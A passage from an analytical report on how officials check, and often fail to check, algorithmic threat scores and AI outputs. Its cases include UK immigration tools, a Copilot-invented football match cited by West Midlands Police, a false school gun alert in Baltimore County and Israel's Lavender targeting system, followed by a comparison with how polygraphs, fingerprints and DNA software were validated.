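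Officers can also make a score worse. del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a woman who reported her husband to the Civil Guard and asked for a protection order. The algorithm rated her risk as low, and the officers reduced it to "not appreciated" without making further inquiries. This reduction seems to conflict with the rule against lowering a level, though the rule may have changed after her case. In September 2020 a Spanish court held the interior ministry responsible for the poor protection she received. In both women's cases, the level ended up too low and officers did not correct it.

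### What the Home Office asks of its staff

In Britain, the software's design may discourage staff from disagreeing with it. The Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses a rule-based tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The department told the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, that IPIC suggests which immigration action to consider next and saves staff from searching for suitable cases. Official inspectors described it more bluntly as a way to assess how removable immigration offenders are and how much harm they pose.

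Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a formal complaint, draws on training manuals that the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests. Staff have to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. Under several sets of rules, they also have longer to change their mind about a rejection than about an acceptance. Privacy International argues in *Automating the hostile environment* that this encourages officials with targets and backlogs to approve recommendations without looking at them critically.

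The Home Office reasonably asks officials why they reject recommendations, since its manuals say the answers help to identify problems in the rules or the data. But those answers will reveal only the mistakes that staff noticed. If an official wrongly accepts a recommendation, there may be no explanation to check later. Lawyers for some of the people affected, quoted by Privacy International, say that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without recording a reason.

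The complaint shows that the Home Office made it easier for staff to accept IPIC's recommendations than to reject them. But it has no figures on how often staff accept the recommendations or how many of those are wrong, so it can't show how much difference this made.

The complaint also covers a second tool, which the Home Office used to review whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. It calculated a "harm score" that set the minimum time a person had to wear the tag. It then recommended keeping the tag or moving the person to a handheld tracker. According to Privacy International, staff could not change the harm score, and the tool could not recommend ending tracking.

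Between May and August 2023, the Home Office carried out 1,768 reviews and ended tracking in 0.9% of them, or about 16. The group treats this as a sign of poor oversight, but most of these people may have needed tracking. The form gave staff no way to say that someone should not be tracked at all, which is stronger evidence of a design fault. The Home Office has said it no longer uses the tool, although a letter it sent in May 2024 mentioned an automated recommendation in one person's case.

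### When officials do not follow the score

Officers and analysts sometimes overrule software. EU staff discarded most of the passenger flags they reviewed, and before the 2017 change, ICE officers overrode most recommendations to release people. Staff may also stop reading the output, as some did in Bristol, and then even correct scores don't help.

Border officers have also found many mistakes once they had a way to report them. According to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, the Home Office switched to a new watchlist system in October 2024. Officers could no longer get wrong records corrected quickly, and the Home Office told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the records. In the first ten days, officers sent 87 requests for corrections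 to a team that could no longer make them.

The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system more than a year later, in October 2025. By March 2026, staff had reported over 6,500 problems, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. The watchlist does not score anyone, and a wrong identity is easier to notice than a wrong prediction. Even so, the officers were clearly not accepting everything they read on the screen. They had the traveller and their documents in front of them, but for a year nobody could act on the errors the officers noticed.

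Officials may also follow a score only when it matches what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023, cited in Akue) call this "selective adherence". An officer might accept a high score for someone from a group they distrust and dismiss the same score for anyone else.

Selective adherence is hard to see in overall figures. Suppose software wrongly flags 100 people in each of two ethnic groups, and officers clear 60 people in the first group and 20 in the second. Overall, they have cleared 40% of the wrong flags, which looks like careful review. But a harmless person flagged in the second group is twice as likely as one in the first to face police action (80% versus 40%). The officers introduced this bias, since the software made the same number of mistakes in both groups. An agency would notice this only if it compared its reviewers' decisions by group.

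### Four ways to improve a review

An officer could record their own assessment before the software shows its score. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before AI advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think more analytically reduced their overtrust in AI advice about healthy meals.

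But participants in both the drone and the aircraft experiments gave their own answer first, and many still abandoned it. Judging first does not reliably protect people from bad advice, especially if they are unsure. A more certain benefit is that it leaves a record the police can use to check the tool. If officers write down a risk level before VioGén shows one, the police can later see which was right more often in cases where the two differed. This can't work for a tool like IPIC that also selects the cases, because staff have no opinion about a person before the recommendation arrives.

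**Giving reasons for acceptance.** Requiring reviewers to give a reason for accepting a recommendation, as well as for rejecting one, would remove the shortcut in IPIC. None of the studies above tested whether this also makes reviewers more accurate, and reviewers could easily fall back on standard phrases. The tagging tool, for example, gave staff text for their reviews stating that the tool had already considered whether tracking was proportionate. A better rule would require reviewers to name at least one fact they checked outside the software. That would take longer, so an agency might reserve it for decisions that would do serious harm if wrong.

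A force could test how well reviewers catch mistakes by planting known false flags. It would take the closed files of people whom investigators have thoroughly cleared, attach high scores and mix them in with real cases. The share of planted files that reviewers reject directly measures how well they catch mistakes. If they catch about half, 96 planted files would be enough to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points. The force would have to withdraw each planted file before anyone acted on it.

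The force should also plant files of people who did turn out to be dangerous. When 99% of flags are wrong, a reviewer who rejects everything would judge all the false ones correctly. With both kinds of file, the force would learn what share of correct flags and what share of wrong flags its reviewers keep, the two numbers needed to calculate the effect of a review. Planted files might also keep reviewers alert.

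The aircraft and drone experiments don't show that more time helps people catch a machine's mistakes. In the aircraft experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers on AI advice in the harder rounds. Horowitz and Kahn made those rounds harder by shortening the time from ten seconds to seven and by hiding more of the aircraft, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. In the drone experiment, participants could think about the final photograph for as long as they liked, yet most of those the robot contradicted changed their answers to match it. Extra time was of little use because they had no new information to consider.

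More time helps if a reviewer can use it to gather information, such as by ringing a witness or checking a date of birth. In 20 seconds, an analyst can do little more than reread the screen. But reviewing every flag in the earlier example would take about 2,000 hours at 15 minutes each, compared with 45 hours at 20 seconds each. An agency short of staff will be tempted to choose the quicker review, as the review times reported for Lavender, an Israeli military targeting system, suggest.

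## What has happened when outputs were not checked?

A wrong output usually has to get past several people before it hurts anyone. In the West Midlands, an AI tool invented a football match, and nobody at the police force looked it up. At a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, safety staff recognised within two minutes that a gun alert was false, but police officers came anyway and drew their guns on pupils. Israeli intelligence officers have said they spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system marked as a militant, although the army disputes their account.

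### The West Midlands: a match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, played Maccabi Tel Aviv with no away supporters in the ground. West Midlands Police had recommended barring them, and on 16 October the city's safety advisory group, a panel the council convenes to advise on public events, had agreed.

The force relied partly on AI output to judge a group of people dangerous, though it did not use a threat score. The Home Secretary asked the chief inspector of constabulary to review its evidence. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) listed eight inaccuracies in a report the force wrote for a further meeting of the panel on 24 October. One was a match between Maccabi and West Ham in November 2023, which never took place. Somebody at the force told the inspectors that it came from a search with Microsoft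 Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

Other errors made Maccabi fans look dangerous by exaggerating what they had done around a match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The invented match did not have that effect by itself.

| What the force told the panel | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Fans threw innocent members of the public into the river | A pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
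| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official Dutch reports mention one assault on one driver |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said they deployed 1,200 |

The public does not know how many of these errors came from Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, refers to confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam originated in a Copilot query. At least one error had a human source. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders told inspectors they had mentioned 5,000 officers to the force, but when discussing a match in Paris.

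Anyone at the force could have checked the West Ham match against a fixture list. The force also had an intelligence structure for validating such material, but some of the report never went through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. Officers had reviewed official Dutch reports that contradicted the claims about the river and the injuries. In November The Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about parts of the force's report, and they did not recognise them.

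People outside the force also had chances to check the evidence. On 9 October the panel's chair asked for a clearer reason to exclude the fans. The force replied the next day with a letter that included questionable claims, some of them from an AI search, and the panel accepted its recommendation six days later. According to the Home Affairs Committee, the panel did not challenge the evidence enough, although the events in Amsterdam were on public record. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who holds the force to account, told MPs that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, but in the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted that intelligence.

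Cooke blames confirmation bias. The force had come to expect trouble from the fans, so it accepted claims that fitted this expectation without examining them closely. The way the Copilot material was passed on made this worse. Evidence the committee saw suggests that staff used Copilot without authorisation and did not at first tell Guildford. Unlike participants in the automation bias experiments, a commander reading a colleague's briefing has no warning that a sentence came from a machine.

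On 1 December Guildford told the parliamentary committee that the match came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI at all and that the match came from a Google search. By then, staff had disclosed internally that Copilot had been used, but nobody had told him. He corrected the record in a letter six days later. The MPs concluded that he had not misled them on purpose, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

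The hallucinated match does not appear to have led to the panel's original decision to ban the fans. The panel made that decision on 16 October after spoken briefings that did not mention the match, which first appeared in the report for 24 October. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an incident summary that is itself AI-generated, gives the impression that the hallucination caused the ban. The other false claims may well have mattered. The force had sent some of them to the panel's chair before the decision, and Cooke thinks they were in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. The panel also meant to use the 24 October report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the ban stayed in place.

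Accurate evidence might have led to the same ban. The force had high-confidence intelligence that some people in Birmingham had called on others to "arm themselves" before the match, and both inquiries accepted that the risk was real. But that intelligence showed a danger to the visiting fans as much as from them. If the force had presented it that way, the panel would have had more reason to ask how police could protect them.

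The ban most directly harmed the supporters who could not see their team. The force also damaged its relations with Birmingham's Jewish community. Before the decision, a representative of the Community Security Trust, a Jewish security charity, warned officers that a ban would feel like an attack on the Jewish community. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played any part in the recommendation.

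Guildford retired in January 2026, and the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, opened an investigation. The investigation had reached no outcome by the IOPC's last update, on 26 August. The IOPC said there was an indication that Guildford and two others, a senior officer and a staff member, may have committed gross misconduct, and that it was investigating two more officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC said disciplinary proceedings would not necessarily follow.

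The force suspended Copilot, according to the OECD summary. The suspension removes one source of false claims but would not have stopped officers from repeating the 5,000 figure. In its reply to the MPs, which the Home Affairs Committee published in April, the government promised to explore stronger guidance for safety advisory groups.

### Baltimore County: an alert that staff had already cancelled

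Baltimore County's public schools use software from Omnilert to look for guns in images from 7,000 cameras. The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County councilman calls for review of school gun-detection system* put the cost at $2.6 million over three years. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was holding a bag of Doritos. He was waiting with friends for a lift home from football practice at Kenwood High School.

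Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the district's own timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two district safety officials and a county police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
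| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

The cancellation therefore came about eleven minutes before the principal raised the alarm. A later CBS News report, *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, seems to put the cancellation after the search, but the district's timeline and the pupils' lawsuit both put it before.

This makes the case very different from the West Midlands one. Omnilert's own monitoring staff had first sent the image on to the district because they thought the object closely resembled a gun. The district's three reviewers then recognised a bag of crisps and made the right decision. If the district had tested how well they caught mistakes, they would have got this case right.

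The problem arose because the district sent alerts and cancellations to other administrators "for awareness purposes". The principal, who had no part in reviewing the image, saw the alert and was supposed to notice a second message withdrawing it. The state's inspector general for education found that she missed the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a second-hand summary of an Ars Technica article, adds that she had received no training on Omnilert and told the school's officer that the object "might not" be a weapon. The message no longer included that doubt by the time police reached the school.

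In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the pupils' lawyer says that the principal overrode the cancellation. That would mean she knew about it and the failure was her decision to reject the check. No court has ruled on this claim, and the inspector general's finding supports the simpler explanation that she did not know about the cancellation.

Officers at the scene were the last people who could have caught the error, but the suit alleges that they had the picture of Allen and did not study it before drawing their guns. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports the lawsuit's claim that at least six police cars arrived and that officers ordered four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no gun. As they left, one officer reportedly thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

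The complaint also says that the alert had a confidence rating of 90%. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that the inspector general found 99% of the alerts in the county's schools to be false, a PPV of about 1%. Alerts with a high rating may be right more often than the average alert, but without figures for each rating, a principal who reads "90%" can't tell how likely the alert is to be right.

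Software with a low error rate can still produce this many false alerts. The pupils' lawyer says there are 12 a day, which across 7,000 cameras is one false alert per camera about every 19 months. Guns in schools are so rare that even at this rate, almost all alerts are false.

Omnilert says that missing a real gun is the worst outcome. That is a reasonable defence of a low PPV if a false alert only leads to three people looking at a picture. The defence would be stronger if anyone had published how many guns the system misses. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the system did not detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025, though no camera can be expected to see a gun under clothing.

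After the Kenwood alert, both the company and the superintendent said that the system had worked as intended. This is true of the cameras and the reviewers, but the district had also chosen who received unreviewed alerts. It could have sent them to other staff only after the reviewers confirmed a gun. In a real shooting, that would delay the warning to principals by up to two minutes, which is a serious drawback. A rule with a smaller drawback would keep the alerts as they are and have police call the central safety office before they respond to a report that began with Omnilert. A call at 7:17 pm would probably have ended the matter.

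The district announced retraining about a week later, according to The Baltimore Banner. The inspector general recommended training twice a year, fewer recipients, and an app that makes cancellations harder to miss, and found no racial bias in the software. The pupils, who are all Black, also complain about how the police treated them, which the finding about the software does not settle.

The four sued the district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026 and asked the court to halt the system's use until training and procedures improve. Omnilert apologised to them and said a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) quotes the district as saying it still uses Omnilert in all its schools.

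### Gaza: 20 seconds for each name

The account of Lavender comes mainly from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, in April 2024. They said that the software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023.

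The officers described one real test, in which intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked names by hand and found that about 90% had links to Hamas (the PPV). The army then approved the system for wide use. If the PPV was the same for all 37,000 people the software marked, it marked about 3,700 of them wrongly.

A PPV of 90% would be remarkable for such a rare target. If 30,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people belonged to armed groups, the software would need a likelihood ratio of about 680 to reach that PPV, more than 100 times the top of Pollanen's range for pretrial tools. An intelligence service that monitors phones might achieve that. But the staff who checked the names may have relied on much of the same intelligence as the software, and a person linked to Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, was not necessarily a fighter. The officers also said that the number of targets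 rose and fell with the threshold, so the PPV at one threshold may not apply at another.

After that test, the check on each individual was minimal. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have few or no women in their ranks. At that pace, checking 37,000 names would take about 205 hours.

Confirming a person's sex is a weak check. Even if half of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, it would leave 1,850 wrongly marked men and raise the PPV only from 90% to 95%. It would not catch the error when a man shared a name with a militant or had been given a militant's old phone, two causes of error the officers mentioned. They said they did not have to look at the raw intelligence behind a mark, and that commanders pressed them for more targets.

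According to the officers, the army often bombed marked men in their homes, and in the early weeks it accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Families could therefore be killed whether or not Lavender had marked the right man. Nobody has published how many people the army killed because of Lavender, so the figure of 3,700 should not be read as a death toll.

The army denied that it uses AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict over what Lavender does, but less over the review, because officers with a long list and impatient commanders could spend 20 seconds on a target even if the rules require an independent examination.

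Later reporting supports what the officers said about civilian deaths. In December 2024 The New York Times described an order from the first day of the war that let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The officers' word is still the only evidence for the error rate and the 20-second checks, and no outside body has published a test of the system.

### A face match that records could disprove

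Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent months in jail in 2025 after facial recognition software wrongly matched her to a suspect in a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time, and prosecutors dropped the case.

The error in the Lipps case was one of identification, so ordinary records could show that she was somewhere else. Police could have asked for those records before anyone arrested her. Lavender's marking of people as members of an armed group falls between identification and prediction, because membership is a present fact but few records can disprove it.

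### Three kinds of checking failure

In these cases, nobody checked the output, the check was too weak to catch the error, or the result of a good check did not reach the person who acted.

| Failure | Clearest example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Nobody looked up the West Ham match | A named source for each claim, and a named person who confirmed it |
| Nominal check | Officers reportedly confirmed only that a Lavender target was a man | New evidence about the person, and the power to reject the output |
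| Check that never reached the person acting | Baltimore staff cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know | One place to confirm an alert's status before anyone responds |

A single case can involve more than one of these problems. In Birmingham, the police force had not checked its own claims, and the safety advisory group was a check on the force in name only. In Baltimore, Omnilert's monitoring staff had approved the picture before the district's reviewers rejected it. The police who pursued Lipps had a face that appeared to match, but apparently nobody checked where she had been.

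A remedy for one failure can be useless against another. Better reviewers would not have helped Allen. Suppose a gun-detection system raises 1,000 alerts, of which 5 show real guns. Reviewers confirm all 5 and cancel 990 of the 995 false ones. If every cancellation is read, police respond ten times and find a gun five times. If 2% of the cancellations go unread and somebody calls the police each time, police respond about 20 more times, and the share of responses that find a gun falls from 50% to 17%. Perfect reviewers would prevent only 5 of the roughly 25 false responses, because the other 20 come from unread cancellations.

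A school district could measure this by telling the police in advance, sending staff a test alert, cancelling it two minutes later, and counting how many people would still have called for armed officers.

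## How does their validation compare with that of earlier forensic instruments?

Police used lie detectors and fingerprints for most of a century before anyone properly measured how often either was wrong. Threat scores are newer, so it is fairer to ask whether their testing is on course to match that of the older instruments. For each instrument, we can ask whether the testers knew the true answers, whether anyone published error rates, whether outsiders ran the tests, and whether the person concerned can challenge the result.

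### The polygraph

A polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. In theory, lying causes stress, which shows in the body. An honest person who fears a false accusation can show the same signs.

The most thorough review is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). According to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Limits of the Polygraph*, the US Department of Energy commissioned it at the request of Congress, after ordering polygraph tests for nuclear scientists. The review analysed 57 studies, almost all of them about specific incidents such as a staged theft. It concluded that when examinees have not learned how to beat the test, the polygraph does much better than chance in such cases but is far from perfect. Typical laboratory results had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.91, well above the median of 0.68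 that Pollanen cites for tools that predict violent reoffending.

The National Research Council thought that real accuracy was almost certainly lower. Volunteers in a laboratory have little to lose by failing the test. In field studies, researchers often couldn't establish who had lied, and sometimes the polygraph test had influenced the outcome of the case used to check it. Similarly, when officers act on a police flag, they can influence the outcome used to check it.

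To show how well the polygraph could detect spies, the reviewers imagined a test with an AUC of 0.90, which is better than they expected in the field. In their example, an agency gives the test to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The PPVs in the last column follow from the other figures.

| Share of spies caught | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Spies who pass | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
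| 80% | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5 | 340 | 5 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

With the first threshold, the agency would investigate 1,606 people to find 8 spies. With the last, it would investigate 41 people but leave 8 of the 10 spies in their jobs. The likelihood ratio is about 5 at the first threshold, within the range Pollanen estimates for pretrial tools, and about 51 at the last.

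The same test has a much higher PPV when used on criminal suspects. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty and the test catches 80% of those, then 4,000 of the 4,800 people who fail are guilty, a PPV of 83%. The National Research Council therefore warned that success in criminal investigations does not justify using the polygraph for screening. Similarly, a validation study of people under arrest is weak evidence of how a threat score will perform on everyone whose neighbours call the police.

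The Department of Energy's screening programme had a more basic problem, because nobody had settled what counted as a correct result. Of the first 2,000 employees tested, 85 reacted strongly enough to need more questioning. All 85 then admitted minor lapses, such as "pillow talk", and examiners cleared them. If the purpose was to find spies, these were 85 false alarms, but some officials counted them as successes. The department had no comparison group, and the National Research Council pointed out that 85 employees who had passed might have admitted just as much under the same questioning, since almost everyone with a security clearance has reportedly broken a minor rule.

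A police force could make the same mistake with a threat score. If the software flags a man as likely to be armed and officers find cannabis in his flat, the force may record a success even though they found no gun. The force would need to decide before the visit what result would make the flag correct.

Polygraph results also depend on who reads the charts. In a 1981 experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz, six experienced interpreters judged the same 30 charts, half of them from people guilty of a mock crime. They used an eight-category scale to rate how confident they were that each person was guilty or innocent. If all six had set their threshold for calling someone guilty at the same point on that scale, the most cautious would have wrongly accused 27% of the innocent people and the most suspicious 76%. Software has an advantage because it gives the same score for the same data, though the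 officers who enter the data may still differ.

Polygraph examiners can call a chart inconclusive, and they will look very accurate if they leave these hard cases out of the count. In nine sets of government data, the share of inconclusive results ranged from 0 to 50%. Developers of a threat score could do much the same by reporting accuracy only for people rated clearly high or clearly low.

The evidence was not very independent either. According to the National Research Council, agencies that ran polygraph programmes funded 21 of the 57 studies, and 16 of those 21 were internal reports. But the reviewers had 57 studies to criticise, far more than outsiders have for Beware or ELITE.

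### Useful without being accurate

Defenders of the polygraph often cite the admissions people make during a test. The National Research Council distinguished validity, which is whether the chart shows who is lying, from utility, which covers the other benefits of testing, such as confessions and deterrence.

A supposed lie detector can elicit admissions even if it has no validity. In a 1978 experiment, Quigley-Fernandez and Tedeschi arranged for students to receive information in advance about a classroom test, then asked them whether they had received it. Only 1 of 20 admitted it when simply asked, but 13 of 20 did so when wired to a non-working machine that they believed was a lie detector.

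Police have used the same trick. New Humanist's *Lie detector tests are bogus* describes a suspect in Detroit in the 1980s who confessed after officers placed his hand on a photocopier and had it print sheets that said "He's Lying".

A polygraph test that deters spies can be useful to a security agency. The handlers of John Walker, a US naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union, reportedly told him to avoid any post that required a polygraph test. The reviewers heard many such stories but found no direct research on whether the polygraph deters spies. They also warned that officials who trust it too much may relax other security measures.

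Pressure to confess also works on innocent people. Slater and Joseph report in *Five-Minute Biometrics Primers* that nearly all US states let police lie to suspects about their polygraph results. They cite 65 cases, from a national register of exonerations, in which someone falsely confessed after some form of police deception. An admission therefore needs checking, and even a true one doesn't prove that the chart was right.

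The polygraph draws out admissions because the person being tested knows about the machine and fears it. A secret threat score can't be defended on these grounds, because most people who have one don't know it, so it can't frighten them into confessing or deter them. An agency could publicise its screening, but random checks might deter people just as well. Officials get most of the benefits that a score provides regardless of its accuracy. ICE's software, for example, gave them a written reason for detaining people.

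### The British argument over the polygraph

The authorities in England and Wales now use the polygraph to supervise some offenders after prison. Tests became mandatory nationally for certain sex offenders in 2014, and the authorities have since extended them to high-risk domestic abusers and terrorism offenders. CREST, a British security research centre, hosted a debate about the practice, *The Polygraph*. Don Grubin, a forensic psychiatrist who led the introduction of polygraph testing, defended it, and Aldert Vrij, a psychologist who studies lie detection, criticised it.

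Grubin's case for the polygraph rests mostly on what offenders disclose. He compared probation areas with and without it, and found roughly five times as many new disclosures relevant to managing offenders in the areas that used it. Earlier tests had revealed that some men were grooming children without their supervisors' knowledge. Those studies used volunteers, but a later mandatory trial, evaluated by the University of Kent, also supported the polygraph's usefulness. Grubin doesn't claim that it predicts who will reoffend, and he doesn't want the results used in court.

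Vrij accepts that polygraph testing produces more disclosures but says it has had no effect on reoffending, the outcome that matters most. He argues that offenders may offer a small admission to satisfy the examiner. He also argues that whichever interview comes last tends to produce something new, and the polygraph test always comes last. Finally, he warns that supervisors may stop looking for danger in offenders who pass.

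Researchers could settle the argument about disclosures by giving some offenders a polygraph test and others an extra interview of the same length with the same examiners, then checking how many of each group's disclosures were true. Reoffending is harder to interpret because if testing prevents some offences but uncovers others that would have stayed hidden, the recorded total might not change.

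The two sides also disagree about accuracy. Grubin said that the National Research Council had found accuracy of 80–90% for tests about a single incident. Those figures are probably AUCs rather than percentages of correct results. The National Research Council calculated that when a test is equally accurate for liars and truthful people, an AUC of 0.8 means that 72.5% of results are correct, and an AUC of 0.9 means 81.8%. Supervision tests also cover months of behaviour rather than one incident, and Vrij complains that practitioners apply the higher figures to these weaker tests.

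The early figures for polygraph tests on terrorism offenders fit the view that what people say matters more than the chart. New Humanist reports that by October 2023 examiners had carried out 88 tests on 39 people, and that four of them went back to prison, one for failing to comply with the testing and three after revealing something relevant to their risk. The legal researchers Marion Oswald and Kyriakos Kotsoglou question whether such disclosures would have emerged anyway through ordinary supervision. In 2020 the two researchers asked British police forces about their use of the polygraph, and 37 of 46 would neither confirm nor deny using it.

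Vrij strongly favours one form of polygraph test, the concealed information test, which checks whether a person recognises details that only the culprit should know. Suppose a burglar took one item from a house, and the examiner reads out six possible items. An innocent person has a 1 in 6 chance of reacting most strongly to the right one. With a second similar question, the chance of reacting most strongly to both right answers is 1 in 36, or about 3%. The examiner can therefore estimate the false positive rate from the design of the test, as long as the details have not leaked. The designers of a threat score cannot estimate its false positive rate this way. But the concealed information test needs a known crime, so it cannot be used to screen people who may not have done anything.

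### Fingerprints and the black-box study

Fingerprint examiners testified for decades without a measured error rate, and some claimed that their method was infallible. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and jailed him for about two weeks. More than one examiner had confirmed the match. *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), a review by the National Academy of Sciences, concluded that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with a high degree of certainty.

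In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) described what better evidence would look like. PCAST said researchers should use black-box studies to test methods that depend on an examiner's judgement. In these studies, many examiners judge samples whose source the organisers know, and the organisers count the wrong answers. The studies are called black-box because they measure how often examiners are wrong without explaining why.

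In a 2011 study, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues tested the accuracy of 169 fingerprint examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each. Examiners wrongly declared a match in about 0.1% of comparisons between different people's prints, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same person. If examiners correctly matched half of the true pairs, the likelihood ratio for a declared match would be about 500, roughly a hundred times that of a typical pretrial tool.

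These figures may overstate the examiners' accuracy. The examiners were volunteers who knew they were being tested, and they could call a pair inconclusive. Staff from the FBI's laboratory also helped to run the study. Because there were only six false matches, PCAST calculated that the true rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 conclusive comparisons. In a second study, by police in Miami-Dade, it could be as high as 1 in 18, though many of the errors may have been clerical.

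PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as valid but wanted jurors to be told about its errors. It found that firearms comparison had too few sound studies and that bite-mark comparison was far from valid. The Department of Justice declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations on which evidence courts should admit. The reviews did not bind the courts, but they gave defence lawyers a published standard to cite. People who are given a threat score have no such standard.

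The organisers of a black-box study can make the samples themselves, so they know whose finger left each print. They can't do the same with future crimes, which is a fair excuse for not running such studies on tools that predict violence. But tools that identify people or places can be tested against known answers. ELITE scores addresses, for example, so DHS could test it on people whose addresses it has already confirmed and publish how often a score of 90 was right.

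### DNA software and the fight over source code

DNA samples from a crime scene often contain a mixture from several people. Software such as TrueAllele and STRmix calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the mixture would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if an unknown person had. Laboratories can check this ratio using mixtures they make from the DNA of known people.

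PCAST considered this software reliable for mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest supplied at least 20% of the DNA. For more complicated mixtures, it wanted more evidence, especially from groups that had not developed the software. These limits are far more specific than anything published for Beware. Similar limits for a threat score would specify which people the developers had tested it on and how old their records could be.

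Defendants have also asked to see the source code. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court refused a defendant access to TrueAllele's code, which its maker regarded as a trade secret. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the prosecution to let the defence examine the code.

The dispute over New York City's own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, shows why access to the code matters. After a federal judge ordered the city to disclose the code in 2016, a defence expert found that the program could drop some data from its calculations without alerting users. That doesn't prove any particular result was wrong, but outsiders could not have learned of this behaviour from the program's published tests.

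To check a tool whose behaviour depends on its data, a defence expert would need the source code, a working copy, the threshold and records of known outcomes. For a simple points list such as ICE's, though, the expert could learn a lot from the scoring rules alone.

### Checklists for terrorism risk

Psychologists and police also use checklists to judge whether someone might commit terrorist violence. The prison and probation service in England and Wales developed ERG22+, which has 22 factors covering a person's engagement with a cause, intent and capability. Another checklist, VERA-2R, is used in several countries. With both tools, an assessor rates the factors and then forms an overall judgement instead of using a formula to calculate a score. A validation study therefore has to test assessors' judgements as well as the checklist.

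The published studies of ERG22+ mainly examine how its factors group together and whether different assessors agree. Agreement is necessary for accuracy, but assessors can agree and still be wrong. These studies don't establish whether people with worse ratings are more likely to commit terrorist offences.

Testing how well a tool predicts terrorist reoffending would be difficult. Suppose researchers follow 200 released prisoners and six of them (3%) commit another terrorist offence. If assessors had rated four of the six as high risk, the tool's sensitivity would be 67%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 22% to 96%. A country with few terrorism offenders might need decades to collect enough cases for a useful estimate, or would have to pool its records with those of other countries.

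Germany's federal police and the University of Konstanz developed RADAR-iTE to rank people police already know from the militant Islamist scene. Starting with known suspects should raise the base rate of violence, but there appears to be no published independent test of the rankings against later violence. Police can reasonably use the rankings to decide whose file to read first, but they would need better evidence to restrict somebody's freedom.

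### Do scores escape scrutiny because they stay out of court?

Threat scores are weakly tested, perhaps because they steer investigations and seldom become trial evidence. If a flag leads officers to a house where they find a gun, prosecutors can show the jury the gun without proving that the flag was reliable. If officers find nothing, there is no trial in which anyone would have to prove it.

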